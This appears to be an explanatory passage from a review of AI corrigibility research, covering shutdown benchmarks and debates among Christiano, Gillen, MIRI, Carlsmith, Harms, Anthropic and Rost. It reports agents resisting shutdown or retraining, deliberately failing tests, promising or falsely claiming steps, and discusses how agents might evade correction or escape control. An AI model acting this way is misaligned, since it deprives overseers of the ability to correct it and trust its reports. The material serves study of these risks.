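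*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a simulated user give an agent a decision about its own future instead of a direct order. In one scenario, a hospital's pharmacy agent finds a fault in its own dose checks and should file a safety report that will get it switched off. The user leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent.

Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26% of cases. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases where agents did this, the step the user needed never happened. In *ShutdownMod*, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for at least 98% of requests in every setting when the check was available, and it also obeyed the most planted requests of any model. It seems to obey almost any order to stop, but this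 is weak evidence of what it will do when the choice is its own.

Larger models were not consistently better or worse here either. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

Reading the conversation often isn't enough to detect self-preservation. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take a step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken one.

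Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of the scenarios at a time. The agent blocked the step in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion and in 12% when it faced restriction instead. In the DeepMind result, the threat of deletion made no difference, but those models already had a clear instruction that settled what they should do.

Paired scenarios suggest that resistance has several causes. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But when a cost-cutting rule required them to drop a service, they protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves (64% of runs versus 51%). An agent told to delete its own memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

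In 43% of its cases of self-preservation, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the user. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the user had already delegated the decision. This scoring is open to dispute, since the same behaviour would count as deference in the off-switch game.

### Why a model stops

All these experiments measure behaviour, so they do not show whether a model that stops is uncertain about what its overseer wants, learned the habit in training, or is following the instruction it ranks highest. Models' own explanations do not settle this. In *SurvAIval*, gpt-oss-120b's private reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 cases of self-preservation, but it told the user so in only 17 of them.

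Failures to stop are just as hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of self-preservation and rated their evidence as consistent but weak. Both used dramatic scenarios, so the models may have been protecting themselves to achieve their goals, or merely reacting to how the researchers set up the scenarios. Recorded sessions from real developers reduce this problem. Outside models that judged the *ShutdownMod* transcripts rated the SWE-chat ones about as likely to be tests as they rated transcripts of ordinary use.

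The three explanations for stopping make different predictions. An agent like the one in the off-switch game should defer less to an overseer who often makes mistakes. A model with a habit of stopping should obey a careless overseer as readily as a careful one. A model that follows instructions should respond mainly to whether those instructions put shutdown or the task first, as Grok 4 did. None of these experiments varied the overseer's reliability.

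*ShutdownMod* also starts only once a request has arrived. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score.

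## The dispute over whether trained corrigibility survives greater capability, 2017 to 2026

Tests of current models can't settle whether trained corrigibility survives greater capability, so researchers argue from how training works and how an agent would treat its own flaws. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible agent will help its overseers make it more corrigible, a reason for optimism that still motivates much of the field.

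### The basin of attraction

Christiano's agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which normally include being able to correct it. Suppose the storage agent wrongly believes that its overseer considers old drafts worthless. If deleting drafts has become the agent's own goal, it will build a successor that deletes them too. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's warning that such distortions may persist or grow as agents build other agents. But if the agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences, whatever they are, it has a reason to help find the mistake. Even an agent that knows these preferences only roughly can tell that the overseer would like it to know them better.

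A range of imperfect agents would therefore move towards the same good result, and designers would only need to start close enough to it. The argument is weaker if the agent is wrong about whether its overseer wants to correct it, because an agent that believes its overseer would rather not hear about problems won't report that belief as a problem.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that people can correct only the flaws they can find. The paper uses the analogy of a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea but can be tested only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and drag, but not what a storm does to rusted bolts. Developers likewise test an AI while it has little control, has learned little on the job and hasn't thought about improving itself. The storm corresponds to the situation after the AI has helped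 run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

In machine learning, the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to behave well when tested.

Progress could stall if some flaws never show up in tests. Suppose an AI has 20 flaws, 15 of which show up in tests, and each round of fixes removes 80% of the remaining visible ones. The total falls to 8, then 5.6, then about 5.1, but never below 5. If each hidden flaw has an independent 10% chance of ending the AI's corrigibility later, the AI has a 59% chance of staying corrigible. With 50 hidden flaws, the chance is 0.5%.

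Gillen tried to estimate the real number by imagining designs that would pass every test but fail later, and concluded that failure is nearly certain. One such design seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. Gillen admits that this method could exaggerate the risk because it rewards inventing far-fetched flaws.

Gillen expects little help from an AI warning people as its flaws emerge, because beforehand the AI can only speculate about how it will change, and afterwards it may no longer want to help. In the comments, a reader asked why there couldn't be a stage in between, when the AI notices a problem and reports it. Gillen replied that people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it at once. The reader answered that changing the habit can take much longer, and that people often lose their religion in stages.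 Gillen accepted the comparison, likened developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this sometimes works.

Another comment pointed out that shipbuilders can test for rust by leaving bolts in warm seawater, which causes years' worth of corrosion in weeks. This works for ships because engineers already know that rust weakens bolts. Gillen objects that AI developers lack the equivalent knowledge. The post's preferred solution is to pause and develop AI systems whose beliefs and desires people can read.

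### Can a Bayesian agent defer indefinitely?

One commenter argued that a good Bayesian agent never stops being correctable, because it updates its beliefs about what people want when its overseer says "never do that again". Gillen replied that this agent behaves corrigibly at first but stops doing so after enough updates, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

The commenter answered that enough contrary evidence can always lower a Bayesian's confidence, just as people would soon change their minds if the sun stopped rising in the east. An agent that sees something it thought had a one-in-a-billion chance gets about 30 bits of evidence, which should even make it look for hypotheses it had never considered. In the +10/−20 example, where people err 5% of the time, seven independent people who say "stop" provide about that much evidence.

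The commenter also claimed, mistakenly, that even a very confident agent has a 50% chance of becoming less confident at its next update. A Bayesian expects its probability to stay the same on average, but a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. If the agent puts the probability of harm at 1%, it has a 94% chance of hearing "go ahead", which lowers that probability to about 0.05%, and a 6% chance of hearing "stop", which raises it to 16%. The average is still 1%, but the agent will probably become more confident that the action is safe.

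The agent can also explain away objections, as in the vanilla ice cream example. If it initially thinks that a confused overseer who objects to everything is far more likely than real harm, no number of objections will stop it.

The commenter accepted that a Bayesian agent will stop listening to people who make enough unreasonable demands, and thought nothing more could be asked of it. In the commenter's view, people would still have all the corrigibility they need, because the agent would respond to real alarm. But the agent decides which demands are unreasonable, and it may decide wrongly. The discussion ended without agreement on what "corrigibility" should mean.

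### The case that corrigibility conflicts with competence

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI's material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more basic reason to expect failure. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems requires finding unanticipated strategies and getting around obstacles, and an agent can use the same skill to get around a safeguard that makes its goal harder to reach. Developers could train the agent to suspend this kind of thinking whenever people try to correct it, but MIRI considers such an exception fragile. It expects most attempts to make an agent both very capable and very corrigible to ruin at least one of those qualities.

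MIRI also doubts that weaker systems would learn corrigibility itself. The untested situations where people need corrigibility most may reveal that an agent has learned only a rough substitute. A model trained on human text might imitate a corrigible assistant for reasons that no longer apply once it is more capable.

MIRI compares training corrigibility to teaching addition from a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9, when the teacher doesn't know the general rule. The teacher can't tell which other sums the pupil needs or whether the pupil has understood. MIRI hoped theory would supply the general rule for corrigibility and held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a really good idea.

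These workshops are weak evidence that no solution exists, and MIRI itself says the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. There has been some progress since, and Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, called Hudson's transformed goals perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap.

MIRI's argument about obstacles is stronger, but it depends on the assumption that the agent has a goal that correction would obstruct. An agent that rules out certain actions, regardless of what they would achieve, may not treat a safeguard as an obstacle to get around.

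### Safe behaviour from alien motives

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith accepts that training may produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. These would be dangerous in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, so he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely instead. Such an AI mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, much as an honest person rejects theft without working out whether it would be profitable. Its reasons can be alien, as long as it behaves safely on every dangerous input it actually meets.

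Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no human would make but are often reliable enough to use, even on images unlike those in their training. He acknowledges that an agent with a long-term goal may search for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, whereas a classifier doesn't search for images that will fool it. He also doesn't claim to solve the problem of AIs that fake good behaviour, or to guarantee that refusals will generalise correctly the first time a mistake could be catastrophic. Alien motives make this harder because they are harder to predict.

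How reliable the refusals must be depends on how many dangerous opportunities the AI gets. Suppose it refuses 99.99% of the time and its failures are independent. With 1,000 opportunities, it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and with 100,000 it will almost certainly fail. Developers can reduce the number of opportunities by restricting what the AI can do, but a more capable AI will find more of them.

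Carlsmith and MIRI disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. MIRI asks whether corrigibility would survive the transition to superintelligence. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate capability, which people could use to make the next generation safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, but he thinks it is more likely to work than they do.

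The conflict with Gillen remains, because Carlsmith wants these intermediate AIs to do research that Gillen expects will expose their hidden flaws. An AI that helps design its successors will learn a great deal and have reason to think about how AIs like itself could be improved. The inputs that matter would then include the AI's own new ideas, which its developers can't list in advance.

Carlsmith and Gillen also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Carlsmith finds it plausible that if strange drives produce fairly safe behaviour in current systems, they could do so in more powerful ones. Gillen thinks good behaviour in tests mostly shows that developers have removed the faults they can see. A useful experiment would train models of different sizes to accept correction, expose them to a kind of change their training did not cover, such as long periods of learning on the job,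 and check whether failures become more common with size. The shutdown tests on current models did not do this, and even a good result would leave the step to superintelligence untested.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks developers create much of the conflict by giving an AI goals other than corrigibility. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to accept correction may have to choose between them. In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms proposed that an agent's only goal should be to empower its overseer without manipulating them. Such an agent would do useful work because the overseer asks for it, not because it cares about the result. Harms developed the idea independently of MIRI.

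*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) lists some of the behaviour that Harms expects from a corrigible agent. The agent keeps records of its reasoning, points out problems its overseer would want to know about, and avoids unwanted side effects. It also takes a narrow view of its job. If its overseer would prefer that people in another country did not die of malaria, the agent should be slow to conclude that the overseer wants it to act on that preference. When told to shut down, it uses common sense about how quickly to do so.

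Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, as empowerment multiplied by low impact, though Harms calls this formula "faux" corrigibility. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A plan that gives the overseer a lot of power but disrupts the world might score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a more modest plan scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. An agent that does nothing scores 1 for low impact but 0 for empowerment, so its total is 0. Unlike Nayebi's ranked utilities, the product allows trade-offs, and the agent would accept half the low-impact score if empowerment more than doubled.

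Because this agent doesn't defer in order to learn something, it has no reason to stop deferring once it knows what its overseer wants. But Gillen points out that it lacks what MIRI originally wanted, an understanding that it may be flawed. Suppose the agent and its overseer are designing the agent's successor, and the agent would prefer a different design. Only the overseer's wishes hold the agent back, so it has a strong incentive to let the overseer make certain mistakes, or even to encourage them. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this.

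Harms also expects an almost-corrigible agent to help people fix its flaws, so the proposal depends on the basin of attraction. Harms has since acknowledged that a large design change could knock an agent out of the basin. In 2025, Ram Potham and Harms proposed a programme of experiments that might show how wide the basin is. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that October, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs.

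### When the overseer dies

An agent whose only goal is to empower its overseer needs to know what to do if the overseer dies. In 2024 Harms thought it should try to leave a note, finish any order it was carrying out and shut down, unless the overseer had named a successor or left other instructions. In November 2026, in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms instead advised the agent to become passive, which means it stops acting on the world but continues to observe and think. If it is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily because it can still listen.

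Harms calls this a best guess and reports that others still favour shutdown. The same choice between staying passive and shutting down arises if a newly started agent believes that its designers left an important part of corrigibility unclear. Staying passive makes it easier to correct a mistake about the facts, but shutting down is safer if the agent's goals are faulty, because an agent that is still thinking can decide to act again.

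A passive agent must also decide whose instructions could end its passivity. An impostor could claim to be the successor, or a real successor could be acting under threat. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes compromised human authority and an unclear chain of command among the difficult cases for designers.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 version generally puts human oversight above Claude's other values, including its ethical judgement, during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to help with something it considers wrong. But it should not deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, try to escape their control, or resist shutdown or retraining.

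Anthropic's main reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model may have bad values or false beliefs without knowing it. People also can't yet check a model's motives well enough to rely on its judgement. Anthropic's constitution therefore sets out that Claude should keep this priority even when it is confident it is right, whereas a confident agent in the off-switch game may stop deferring. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes hold back when acting alone would have been better, and plans to give it more autonomy as trust grows.

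The constitution is closer to Carlsmith's proposal than to Harms's, because Claude is meant to reject certain actions but also to care about other things. According to *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith wrote the essay before joining Anthropic, where he now works. Harms's concern about competing goals applies here, since a model that cares about preventing harm may have a reason to resist retraining that it expects to make it harmful. Davidson lists this choice between accepting retraining and preventing harm as another hard case. The constitution clearly states which should take priority, but that doesn't show that the trained model will follow it under pressure.

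### Three ways to limit a superintelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with a limited role in government, and argues that keeping it corrigible seems to require one of three things:

1. It accepts limits that it could overcome. Rost says this only restates the problem of aligning it.
2. Its architecture makes escape impossible, however capable it is. Nobody has shown how to build this.
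3. It lacks the ability to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.

The third option is not quite a contradiction, because escape depends on access as well as intelligence. A brilliant system that can only return proofs for a computer to check has few ways to act on the world. But Rost's system helps govern, so it needs much more access.

Carlsmith, Harms and Anthropic all rely at least partly on the first option. Rost is right that this option leaves an alignment problem, but that problem may be easier than teaching an agent everything people value. If MIRI's argument is correct, the problem becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.

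Rost compares the first option to the Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. But a dictator who refused to resign would have faced other Romans who understood what he was doing and could punish him, while a superintelligence might face nobody who could do either.

Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that a capable agent might choose to remain corrigible because it governs better when people trust it. Such an agent would accept correction only while its own reasoning favoured doing so, so people would have to rely on the same judgement they wanted to be able to correct.
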